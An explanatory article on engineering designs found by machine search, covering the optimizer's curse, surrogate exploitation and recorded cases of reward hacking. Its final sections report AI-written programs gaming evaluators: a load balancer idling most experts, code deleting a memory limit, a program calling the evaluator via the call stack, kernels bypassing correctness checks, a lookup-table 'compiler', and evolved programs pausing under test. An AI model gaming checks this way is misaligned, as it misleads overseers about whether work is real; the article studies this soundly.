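# Engineering designs found by machine search: how far they can be trusted when they beat human baselines

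## How search algorithms find engineering designs

In machine search, an algorithm proposes engineering designs, scores them and uses the scores to propose better ones. Engineers have sized beams and shaped wings this way for decades. More recently they have added reinforcement learning and agents built on large language models, and the results now include computer chip circuits, robots, medical implants and data-centre scheduling software. Many of these designs score better than experts' designs. The score usually comes from a simulator, a computer model of the product, and a search can raise it by exploiting the simulator's errors as easily as by improving the design.

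### The search loop

Before a search can start, a person must choose a way to write designs down so that a computer can change them. A beam may need only two numbers, its width and height. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,650 numbers to describe a stent, the small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes each small robot with a list of placed parts, a list of connections and a timed program for the motors. A complete design written in such a notation is called a candidate design.

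The notation used to describe a design limits what a search can find and affects how well the search goes. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), language models built machines for the game Besiege. The models did much better when they specified each part's position by attaching it to a face of another part than when they gave its coordinates.

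The search method submits its candidate to an evaluator, which is whatever gives the candidate its score: a simulator, a test suite, a formula or a physical test. The score is the objective, the number that the search tries to raise or lower. The evaluator also checks the constraints, the limits that a design must respect however good its objective. The method then picks its next candidate in the light of the result, and goes on until it has spent its search budget, which engineers count in evaluations or in computing time. Nehme and colleagues put the problem in one line:

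minimise f(x) subject to V(x) = 1, with at most B calls to V

Here x is a robot with its program, f is its mass or its crossing time, and V is the simulator's result, which is 1 if the robot obeys the building rules and crosses the obstacle from three slightly different starts, and 0 otherwise. For these tasks the budget B was 50. Budgets vary widely because some evaluators take much longer than others. A software test may take seconds, while one stent simulation took about two hours on one processor core, and Starostina and colleagues allowed fifteen simulations.

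An objective is often a proxy, an easily computed measure that stands in for the quantity that matters. For the stent, the objective was a high percentile of the strain in its bends, which stood in for whether the metal would survive being opened inside an artery. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a proxy can fail with the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter, which it can do by hiding things under the table.

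Simulators also differ in fidelity, meaning how much of the real physics they represent and how accurately. The two-hour stent simulation left out the step in which a machine crimps the stent onto its balloon. If even a reduced simulation is too slow, engineers can fit a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulator.

People judge the result of a search against a human baseline, a design made by experts. The baseline often supplies the constraints too. The redesigned stent had to stay as wide inside as the original, within a small tolerance, and use no more metal. Starostina and colleagues wrote every such limit as an absolute amount rather than a percentage. A longer stent shortens by a smaller percentage when it expands, so the search could have met a percentage limit without improving the design.

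### Four ways to choose the next candidate

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A policy, usually a neural network, makes a series of choices, such as which part to place next and where, and the evaluator gives the finished design a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make choices that led to high rewards more likely. This normally takes many evaluations, but the trained policy can be reused. *SciDesignBench* (2026) contrasts a trained policy, which can attempt a new target in a single pass, with classical search, which needs a new optimisation run for each target. Zhang and colleagues trained an open language model on rewards from their simulator and found that this training improved the best machine discovered within a fixed number of attempts. A known drawback is that the policy's proposals can become more alike as training continues.

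Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. It scores them, discards most of the poor ones and makes new candidates by changing the survivors at random (mutation) or combining two of them (crossover). It needs only a design's score, not the reason for it, so it works on almost any design a computer can represent. However, the whole population can settle early on one mediocre design. Common remedies are to evolve several populations separately, or to keep the best candidate of each type even when another type scores higher. Random variation can also be very inefficient. In Nehme and colleagues' simulator, neither random search nor a genetic algorithm, the classic evolutionary method, produced a robot that crossed any obstacle when given 30 simulations per obstacle and the full inventory of parts.

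Surrogate-based search spends computing effort on deciding where to look, in order to save evaluations. Its standard form is Bayesian optimisation, which *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022) traces into engineering through a method by Jones and colleagues called Efficient Global Optimization. The algorithm evaluates a few designs and fits a surrogate, typically a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score for every untested design together with a measure of its own uncertainty. An acquisition function turns those two numbers into a value for trying each design next. A common choice is expected improvement,

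EI(x) = E[max(0, f_best − f(x))]

which is the average amount by which x would undercut the best score so far, counting a worse result as zero. The algorithm evaluates the design with the highest value, refits the surrogate and repeats.

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends the method for problems with fewer than 20 variables where each evaluation takes minutes or hours. Variants for more variables exist, but Starostina and colleagues point out that the designers of these variants test them with budgets of hundreds to thousands of evaluations. One variant needed 20 to 30 evaluations just to find the two variables that mattered among 100. On a small problem with four variables and thirteen simulations, however, a good Bayesian optimiser was competitive with language models.

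Language-model agents read about earlier candidates and then write the next one. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the model replaces random mutation in an evolutionary loop. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, and the system returns only the top-ranked correct programs to its database. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the model's prompt contains a task description, some earlier programs with their scores, and the program to improve.

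Other agents work without a population and use tools more as an engineer would. The stent agent received the strain in every bend, wrote its own code to analyse the full results, and could check a design file against the building rules without using up a simulation. These agents are distinctive because they start with general engineering knowledge, which helps to explain how they can now redesign a stent in fifteen simulations or design walking and rope-gripping robots.

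### A worked example

A small problem shows what all four methods do with a gap in the evaluator. A steel cantilever, a beam fixed at one end only, is 1 m long and carries F = 1,000 N at its free end. The tip may sink by δ = 5 mm. For a solid rectangular section of width b and height h, and ignoring the beam's own weight, the textbook formulas are:

- deflection: δ = FL³ / (3EI), with I = bh³ / 12
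- bending stress: σ = 6FL / (bh²)
- mass: m = ρLbh

Steel has a stiffness E of 200 GPa and a density ρ of 7,850 kg/m³. The deflection limit then fixes the product of width and height cubed:

bh³ = 4FL³ / (Eδ) = (4 × 1,000 × 1³) / (200×10⁹ × 0.005) = 4×10⁻⁶ m⁴

Suppose the human baseline is a beam 20 mm wide. To keep its deflection to 5 mm, it must be about 58 mm high, and it weighs 9.2 kg. Its bending stress is 88 MPa, well under a limit of, say, 250 MPa. A search then minimises the mass within the same deflection and stress limits, with a minimum width of 2 mm. Stiffness is proportional to the cube of the height, but mass only to the height, so the best beam is tall and thin. When the deflection is exactly 5 mm, the mass is proportional to b^(2/3), where b is the width, so a narrower beam is always lighter. Reinforcement learning, evolution, a surrogate or a language model using these formulas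 would all arrive at a beam 2 mm wide and 126 mm high. It weighs 2.0 kg, a saving of 78%, and passes the stress check at 189 MPa.

Anyone who hung the load on this beam would see it twist and swing out sideways. The name for this is lateral-torsional buckling, and for a narrow cantilever with the load acting through the middle of its end section it sets in at

P_cr = (4.01 / L²) × √(E·I_y·G·J), with I_y = hb³ / 12 and J ≈ hb³ / 3

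where G, the resistance of steel to shearing, is about 77 GPa. For the thin beam E·I_y is 16.8 N·m² and G·J is 25.8 N·m², which gives a buckling load of about 84 N, a twelfth of what the beam has to carry. Both stiffnesses depend on the cube of the width, and the search cut the width to a tenth.

| Beam | Width × height | Mass | Bending stress | Buckling load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 20 × 58 mm | 9.2 kg | 88 MPa | over 30,000 N |
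| Search without a buckling check | 2 × 126 mm | 2.0 kg | 189 MPa | 84 N |
| Search with a buckling limit of 2,000 N | 6.6 × 85 mm | 4.4 kg | 127 MPa | 2,000 N |

Buckling is an ordinary way for structures to fail. A bridge near Tarbes, France, collapsed in 1897 when its beams buckled laterally, and Draper (1956) dates engineers' interest in the problem from that accident in *An Experimental Verification of the Lateral Stability of I-Beams*. Draper loaded a model steel cantilever until no adjustment would keep it straight, and measured buckling loads consistently below those predicted by the theory for I-beams, but within about 10% of them. *Buckling of columns and plates*, a chapter of a university textbook, estimates that buckling governs the design of about half of an airplane's structure.

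Simulation software can also predict lateral torsional buckling. Ansys' *Lateral Torsional Buckling of an Elastic Cantilever Subjected to Transverse End Load* is a standard test in which six ways of modelling a thin cantilever give buckling loads between 0.2% below and 6% above the reference value. But someone has to request a buckling analysis. However fine its mesh, a routine linear stress calculation gives a deflection and a stress for the 2 mm beam without warning of buckling.

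The 2 mm beam is an evaluator exploit, a design that scores well because of a fault or gap in the evaluator. Machine-learning researchers often call this reward hacking. The search worked correctly, and the deflection and stress formulas are accurate for a beam that stays upright. But the evaluator's omission, which was harmless for the 20 mm beam, became decisive in the region where the search found its minimum. Random error in the scores would have further inflated the winner's apparent advantage, which is a separate problem caused by selection.

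Discarding the result would also be a mistake. With a buckling limit of twice the working load, the search finds the beam in the last row of the table, which still saves 52%, about two thirds of the original saving.

### Three meanings of "better"

Claims about machine-found designs tend not to distinguish between three comparisons that need different evidence. The design can be compared with one made by people, with what an older algorithm would have found, or with the existing product in use.

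A comparison shows that a design beats a human one only if the same evaluator scores both under the same constraints and the margin exceeds the evaluator's noise. Starostina and colleagues measured that noise by rebuilding four designs with a change too small to matter. The scores moved by up to 0.003, while the original stent's score was 0.160, so they treated two designs as different only if their scores differed by more than 0.004.

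The human baseline also has to be a serious attempt at the same objective. The 20 mm beam is a poor baseline because nobody had tried to make it light. The choice of human result matters too. Zhang and colleagues divided the models' best scores by the average score of experienced players. This ratio is useful as a scale, which is how they intend it, but it would overstate the models' performance if read as the result of a contest.

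A claim to have beaten a conventional optimiser, meaning an established non-learning search method such as simulated annealing or an industrial shape optimiser, is more about the method than the design. Finding the cantilever is no evidence for a learning method, because a few lines of algebra find the same beam. Good evidence comes from comparing methods under the same conditions. *Temporal Property-driven Design Space Exploration with Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation using the same simulator, design encoding and reward. It reports the best reward over repeated runs and the number of simulations each method needs to reach a good design.

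Methods are harder to compare fairly when they describe a part differently. Starostina and colleagues tested the industrial optimiser Tosca against their agent with the same fifteen simulations, but Tosca reshapes the simulation mesh directly and doesn't change the 1,650 numbers that the agent could set.

To know whether a design is better in the real world, engineers have to measure the built object or compare it in service with whatever it replaced. Nehme and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap for their robots as the probability that a design that passes in simulation fails when built. They based their first simulator on public data about the parts, and all 15 robots that passed in it failed on the real course, an observed gap of 100%.

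A design can also perform well in real use while the other two comparisons remain open. Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve, in production for over a year, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company describes this as a measured gain over Google's previous practice, but a conventional optimiser might have found the same rule.

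## Why the highest-scoring design is usually overrated

Even a simulator that is right on average tends to overrate the design that wins a search. Each score reflects both the design's merit and some simulator error. Choosing the highest of many scores favours good designs, but it also favours designs whose errors happened to raise their scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options such as investments by their estimated value.

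*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let v be the estimated value of an option and μ its true value. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then

μ_k − v_k ≤ μ_m − v_m

because v_k is at least as high as v_m, and μ_k is no higher than μ_m. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average. The left-hand side, the surprise after choosing k, therefore averages zero or less, and it averages less than zero whenever the estimates could have led to a wrong choice.

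Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options. When all three were equally good, the winner fell short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, since luck then has less influence on the choice. An error in the simulation model made the shortfall shrink too fast in the original figures. For options one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised it from 0.22 to 0.54.

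*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributes the problem to the naive estimate of the winner's value. If all the scores are equally reliable, the top-scoring design is still the best bet, but it will probably perform below its score.

### How much of the winner's gain is real

Suppose a search scores each candidate by its percentage gain over the human baseline. The true gains θ follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The simulator adds an independent error ε, also normal with mean zero, whose standard deviation is σ. The score is y = θ + ε, and the best estimate of the true gain behind a given score is

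E[θ | y] = y × Cov(θ, y) / Var(y) = y × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The shrinkage factor, τ²/(τ² + σ²), is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between designs. It applies equally to the winner and every other candidate, because the search picked the winner by score alone and the formula already accounts for the score.

With 1,000 candidates, τ = 1% and σ = 2%, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) = 2.24%. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 7.2%. The shrinkage factor is 1/5, so its true gain is about 1.45% and the other 5.8 points are error. One of the 1,000 designs probably has a true gain of about 3.2%, but these scores are not enough to identify it.

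| Candidates | Simulator error σ | Winner's score | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 7.2% | 1.45% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.55% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

Cutting the simulator's error to a quarter of its original size halves the winning design's score but doubles its true gain. Testing 15 candidates in the more accurate simulator yields a slightly better design than testing 1,000 in the less accurate one, though its score is only about a quarter as high. A large reported gain can therefore indicate a poor simulator.

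These figures assume that the average candidate is as good as the human baseline, but it is often worse. If the average true gain is μ, the estimate becomes μ + (y − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²). With μ = −2% and the larger error, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 5.2% above the baseline but is actually about 0.5% below it.

Poor proposals are common. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. They also scored the candidates on 600 held-out items, which the search could not use. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals were real improvements. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the search used 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256, which made the scores less noisy.

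Shrinkage can also change which design ranks first. Suppose one candidate scores 4% in a region where the simulator's error is 0.5%, and another scores 6% where the error is 3%. With τ = 1%, the estimated true gains are 3.2% and 0.6%, so the lower-scoring design is the better choice.

### What a second evaluator adds

Suppose engineers rerun the 7.2% winner in another simulator whose errors have the same standard deviation of 2%. If those errors are independent of the original simulator's, the new score will average 1.45%, the true gain. But if the correlation between the errors is ρ, the average new score is

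y × (τ² + ρσ²) / (τ² + σ²)

With ρ = 0.5, this comes to about 4.35%, because the new simulator repeats half of the original error. An engineer could easily think this confirms more than half the gain, but the true gain is only a third of 4.35%. At ρ = 1, the rerun reproduces the full 7.2% and is useless as a check.

A check on a design's score is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the errors in the original evaluation. Two simulators from different vendors may still share material data, a turbulence model or a simplified geometry, and any of these makes their errors correlated.

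Averaging several simulators during the search has the same limitation. With ten independent simulators, the winner of 1,000 candidates would have a true gain of about 2.7%. If the errors of any two simulators have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of simulators leaves an error of about 1.4%, and the winner's true gain cannot exceed about 1.9%.

### Errors that more evaluations do not remove

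Most engineering simulators are deterministic or nearly so, so repeated runs give a design almost the same score each time. Estimating σ from those runs would give a value close to zero even if the simulator were badly wrong. Engineers instead need to rescore a sample of designs with a better evaluator and compare the two sets of scores. The sample should include ordinary candidates as well as winners.

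Some systematic error is harmless. If a simulator underestimates every car's drag by 3%, the percentage gain over a baseline scored in the same simulator is still correct. Errors that vary from design to design, like the missing buckling check in the cantilever example, are dangerous because a search can move towards the designs whose scores they inflate.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming*, 2026, a chapter of a Harvard textbook on chip design). *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. In "regressional" Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top design tends to do worse than its score suggests. Shrinkage, which pulls the score toward the average, corrects for this. In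 "extremal" Goodhart, optimisation pushes designs outside the range in which the correlation held. This problem is harder to anticipate because a weak search may show no sign of it.

The highest-scoring design is especially likely to be overrated when the scores come from a surrogate model. A surrogate learns from designs that have already been evaluated, and it can be badly wrong about designs unlike them. A search for better designs tends to move towards these unfamiliar ones. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods that optimise using only a fixed dataset, calls the result "objective hacking".

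Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, found that a search for better simulated walking robots produced designs worse than the best one in its training data. They trained a neural network to predict a robot's score from the 60 numbers that described it, using about 25,000 robots with known scores. They then changed the designs step by step in whatever direction raised the prediction. The best of 128 optimised robots had a true score of 0.293 on the benchmark's scale and the median robot scored 0.134, compared with 0.565 for the best robot in the training data.

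### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to penalise uncertainty. If a surrogate predicts a gain m(x) for a design x with uncertainty s(x), the search can maximise the lower confidence bound

m(x) − k × s(x)

where k sets the degree of caution. This reverses the usual attitude of Bayesian optimisation, which often seeks out uncertain designs because it can evaluate them and learn from the result. As Kim and colleagues explain, a search that cannot make new evaluations has reason to avoid them.

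The penalty is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate it uses. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) points out that standard neural surrogates provide no such estimate and can overestimate a design without warning. Gaussian processes do provide one, but Kim and colleagues note that the computation these models require grows with the cube of the number of data points, and that the approximate estimates from neural networks are less reliable. A surrogate's uncertainty estimate also covers only its error in predicting the simulator's output, so it does not account for physics that the simulator leaves out.

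Trabucco and colleagues' remedy was to train the surrogate to be pessimistic where a search is likely to exploit it. Their training procedure takes a design from the data, improves it for 50 steps according to the current surrogate, and lowers the surrogate's prediction at the point it reaches. To keep all predictions from sinking, it also raises those for designs in the data. The quantity that training minimises is

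½ × (mean squared error on the data) + α × (mean prediction at designs the search reaches − mean prediction at designs in the data)

If α is too small, the search can still exploit the surrogate's errors, and if it is too large, the search never moves beyond the designs in the data. Under simplifying assumptions, Trabucco and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the surrogate does not, on average, overestimate the designs the search finds.

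For the walking robot, conservative training raised the median true score from 0.134 to 0.519. But on a task of designing superconducting materials, it lowered the median from 0.476 with ordinary training to 0.386, slightly below the best material in the data. The materials comparison is less reliable because its "true" score came from another learned model.

Later methods try to restrain the search while excluding fewer good designs. Kim and colleagues describe surrogates trained to vary smoothly, groups of surrogates that correct one another, and surrogates that learn only to rank designs. Others use generative models to keep proposals close to realistic designs. Restraint can still keep a search from reaching good designs. *ROMO* (2023) considers searches that start from mediocre designs and must pass through unfamiliar ones to reach a good one, so the surrogate must be reliable along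 the whole path. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still treats where a surrogate needs to be accurate as a fundamental question for the field.

Robust optimisation deals with quantities that engineers know only within a range, such as friction, material stiffness or manufacturing tolerances. The search minimises the worst result over that range:

minimise over x: max f(x, u), for all u in U

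where u stands for the uncertain quantities and U for the values they might take. Suppose wing A has a drag of 100 units at the assumed speed and 125 at a slightly higher one, while wing B has 104 and 108. An ordinary search picks A. A robust search picks B, giving up 4% at the assumed speed to avoid the much larger loss. The three slightly different starting positions in Nehme and colleagues' robot test apply the same idea on a small scale.

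Checking robustness takes many more simulations. Ten uncertain quantities, each set high or low, give 1,024 combinations per candidate. At two hours per simulation, as for the stent, testing them all would take 85 days on one processor core, so engineers usually test a selection. The range U also covers only the uncertainties someone thought to include. Varying the stiffness of steel, however widely, would not have revealed that the thin cantilever buckles.

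The search can also score each design by the lowest prediction from several surrogates. When Trabucco and colleagues tried this on the walking robot, the score of the best optimised design rose from 0.293 to 0.479, still below the 0.565 of a design already in the data. The surrogates were all trained on the same designs, so they probably shared many of their errors.

The simplest remedy is to evaluate the finalists again. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if engineers choose a design using one set of scores and estimate its value from an independent, unbiased set, then on average the estimate will match the design's true value. However, evaluations reserved for this estimate can't also be used to choose the design. *Valuing Winners* (2026) accordingly treats picking the best option and estimating its value as separate aims that need different corrections.

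A fresh score can still be far off in a single case. In the numerical example, the independent score for the 7.2% winner averages 1.45% but has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Hu and Tang found that using 64 unused test items removed the average bias, but single estimates of a gain were still about 6 points off. If engineers retest twenty finalists and choose the one with the best new score, they are selecting on error again, so the new winner needs another fresh evaluation.

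For surrogates, a fresh evaluation usually means running the full simulator. *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction* (Lei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this throughout the search. A conventional computational fluid dynamics (CFD) solver starts from the surrogate's prediction of the airflow around a shape and refines it. On unfamiliar shapes taken from real airfoil optimisations, this greatly reduced the surrogate's errors. In a practical airfoil search, the method was still 15.5 times as fast as ordinary CFD.

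Checking every proposal with the evaluator also limits the damage from a bad surrogate. In one experiment in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026), a useless surrogate wasted only 31 of 60,000 simulation runs because the evaluator could reject its proposals. Bad surrogates did much more harm when they replaced the evaluator, since each could cause a series of failed steps.

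### Where the theory stops

The bias is optimistic whether or not the distributions are normal. The proof at the start of this section requires only unbiased estimates, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives a similar optimistic bias for decisions optimised on a sample of data. However, the shrinkage formula above, which gives the size of the bias, relies on normal distributions and independent errors, and real simulators can violate both assumptions.

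Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 candidates and a 2% error, one candidate in a hundred also triggers a fault that falsely adds 15 percentage points to its score. About ten candidates will trigger it, and one of them will almost certainly win. The winner will score about 18%, but its true gain will be about 0.7%, compared with the 3.7% that the shrinkage formula would predict. If the search tried only fifteen random candidates, there would be an 86% chance that none of them triggered the fault.

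*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure (here, a design's score) as the goal (the design's merit) plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, only a weak form of Goodhart's law holds, and a higher score still means a better design on average. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme merit, the highest-scoring designs tend to be worse than those just below them. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that error and merit are independent. This did not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both were rare. For the case where extreme errors are frequent, they constructed an example in which further optimisation did harm.

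Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that the normal model is a fair approximation for one round of selection. Its prediction of how much of the winner's advantage was real differed from the measured share by an average of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it overestimated that share where a few rewrites were disastrous. The model was less accurate over many rounds. With 16 test items, the measured gains from later accepted changes were too high by 5.2 points on average, while the model had predicted 9.7. One possible reason is that the version to beat already had a lucky score, which made it harder for another lucky candidate to replace it.

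A search can also suffer less from the curse because its simulator is accurate for the designs being searched. *CANTO* (Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) used a surrogate to optimise a simplified car body with six adjustable dimensions, keeping each within the range of the training data. Its designs had 4.4 to 20.4% less drag than the best comparable ones in the dataset, and new CFD runs agreed with the surrogate to within 2.2%. With errors that small, most of the predicted gain had to be real, assuming the CFD itself was accurate.

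The highest-scoring design occasionally performs better than predicted. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design (2026)* reports a search on a type of car that was not in its surrogate's training data. The method detected that the shape was unfamiliar and used CFD results for 150 new geometries to adapt and test the surrogate. The surrogate then predicted a drag reduction of 5.3% for the chosen design, and CFD gave 7.4%.

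Prior knowledge helps too. Suppose an agent's proposals average 2% better than the baseline and it tests only fifteen of them, with τ = 1% and σ = 2% as before. Its winner scores about 5.9% and has a true improvement of about 2.8%, nearly twice the true improvement of the winner from 1,000 uninformed candidates, which scored 7.2%. This supports using agents like the one that redesigned the stent in fifteen simulations. But the number of candidates has to include those from every run the engineers chose from. If they run the agent a hundred times and report the best result, the expected overstatement rises from about 3 percentage points to about 6.

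## Recorded cases of designs that exploited their evaluator

Researchers have encountered evaluator exploits for decades, but for a long time they shared the stories mostly by word of mouth. In 2020 Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection from digital evolution, the field that breeds programs and simulated creatures by mutation and selection. In one experiment on self-copying programs, the researchers wanted to block every mutation that sped up copying, so they tested each mutant in isolation and discarded the fast ones. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to halt when they received the test environment's inputs and to resume copying outside it.

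*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, is the sequel to that collection and extends it to the rest of machine learning. It contains 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers. Scientists reported 16 of them for the first time, and the others come from interviews, blog posts and papers. Many are about video games, but a few are close to engineering design.

### A radio, a fusion reactor and a stored answer

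In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They evaluated real circuits, which a computer assembled by opening and closing switches between transistors on a board. They left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's rhythm, to see what the search would use instead. The objective rewarded any output signal, then a frequency of 25 kHz, then a steady rhythm.

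One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The search had produced a radio receiver, in which the tracks of the circuit board acted as an antenna and the transistors amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The evaluator sampled each output for only 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of these signals were steady for that long. Testing real hardware had removed the simulator's errors, but it had also exposed the circuits to outside signals that could raise their scores.

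In a case similar to the cantilever that buckled, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable, as its objective required, but partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The plasma physicists were impressed but asked the team never to do it again. Nobody had thought to write a rule against it because no human engineer would have used those coils that way. The team removed the coils from the network's control and retrained it, and the new controller worked without the strain.

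FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs that construct mathematical objects. It found the largest improvement in 20 years to a bound in the cap set problem, which concerns sets of points with no three in a line. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search also produced programs that exploited the evaluator. Some returned complex numbers when the scoring code was written for ordinary numbers. One program found the correct answer, which the evaluator kept in memory for comparison, and changed it to something easier to match.

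Anecdotes like these show how a search can exploit its evaluator. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody counted the searches that went well and people prefer to retell the strangest cases. Small exploits may also be undercounted, because one that adds 3% to a score looks like ordinary progress and its designers may never examine it, whereas a circuit that turns out to be a radio is hard to overlook.

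### Exploits found while improving software

More recent cases come from language-model agents that improve data-centre software. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three such systems on ten research problems and described several exploits they encountered.

The best known involves a load balancer for a mixture-of-experts model, a language model divided into many sub-networks called experts. Each piece of text goes to only a few experts, so some are much busier than others. The load balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and which graphics processor (GPU) should hold each copy. Half of its score came from how quickly it ran, and the other half from

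balance = average load per GPU / highest load on any GPU

If four GPUs handle 100, 60, 40 and 40 units of work, the average load is 60 and the balance is 60/100, or 0.6. A perfectly even spread scores 1 regardless of how much work gets done, so a load balancer that discards almost everything and leaves each GPU with 2 units also scores 1.

The language model produced a design that exploited its evaluator by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. This achieved high balance but would have left most of the model unused. Cheng and colleagues corrected the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. The best load balancer from the search still matched the balance of one from an unnamed leading AI laboratory, and it cut the running time from 19.5 to 1.51 milliseconds.

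In two of their other cases, programs changed code outside the part they were meant to improve. In a task about placing models on GPUs, a program deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. The deletion should have caused an error, but the program caught it and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In Cloudcast, a task about copying data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible, a program left out some of the data and appeared to cut costs by 90%.

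Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found a more elaborate exploit when they used Cloudcast in a comparison of search methods. When one function in a program calls another, the computer keeps a list of the calls still in progress, known as the call stack. The evaluator has to call a candidate program in order to score it, so the evaluator's own functions are on that list while the candidate runs. A program written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash took advantage of this in three steps:

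1. It read the call stack and looked for functions with "sim", "eval" or "runner" in their names.
2. It tried to call those functions itself, to score several possible data routes.
3. It returned whichever route scored best.

The task was to write an algorithm that finds good routes from prices and network speeds. One program instead tried to get the answers from the evaluator, which would not be available in a working cloud network. Sakarvadia and colleagues found such programs by reading the code and do not say how common they were.

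In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. It reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Programmers outside the company reran some of the kernels and found that the gains disappeared. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels bypass the check that their output was correct. The company apologised, tightened its test harness and said it would revise the results.

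### Comparing visible and hidden scores

Held-out tests, like those Hu and Tang used, can also measure how far a program's score misleads. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied them to 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an entire operating system. The coding agents could see one set of tests, each of which checked one feature. The hidden tests combined those features in ways the written specification already required, and a reference program passed both sets. Their measure is

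gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates tended to be larger on larger tasks. The worst gap was 21 percentage points when the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and no hidden tests. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

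More searching did not close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tracked it step by step for three coding agents, and the typical gap stayed above zero throughout. For two of the agents, it started small and rose later in the search. The largest gaps persisted and often grew. The typical gap stayed flatter when the search kept refining its best program so far. Longer searches gave the agents more time to improve their programs, but also to find changes that helped only with the visible tests.

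In one run, a search for a program that compiles the C programming language chose an exploit over a genuine compiler. An agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, an agent compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, ran them, and stored what they printed in a table of 2,900 lines. The new "compiler" looked up its input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search ranked programs by visible score, so it kept the lookup program and dropped the real compiler.

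Such blatant exploits were rare in Zhao and colleagues' results. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping records could not use columns produced by joining two tables. As with the 2 mm beam, the misleading visible score came from an omission in the evaluator rather than cheating.

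The gap is therefore a good measure of how far a visible score overstates a program's quality, but a poor estimate of how often agents deliberately exploit tests, because part of it may reflect the difficulty of combining features. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could combine the features but had lacked the incentive. The gap barely changed on several other tasks, and it rose by 25 points for the C compiler.

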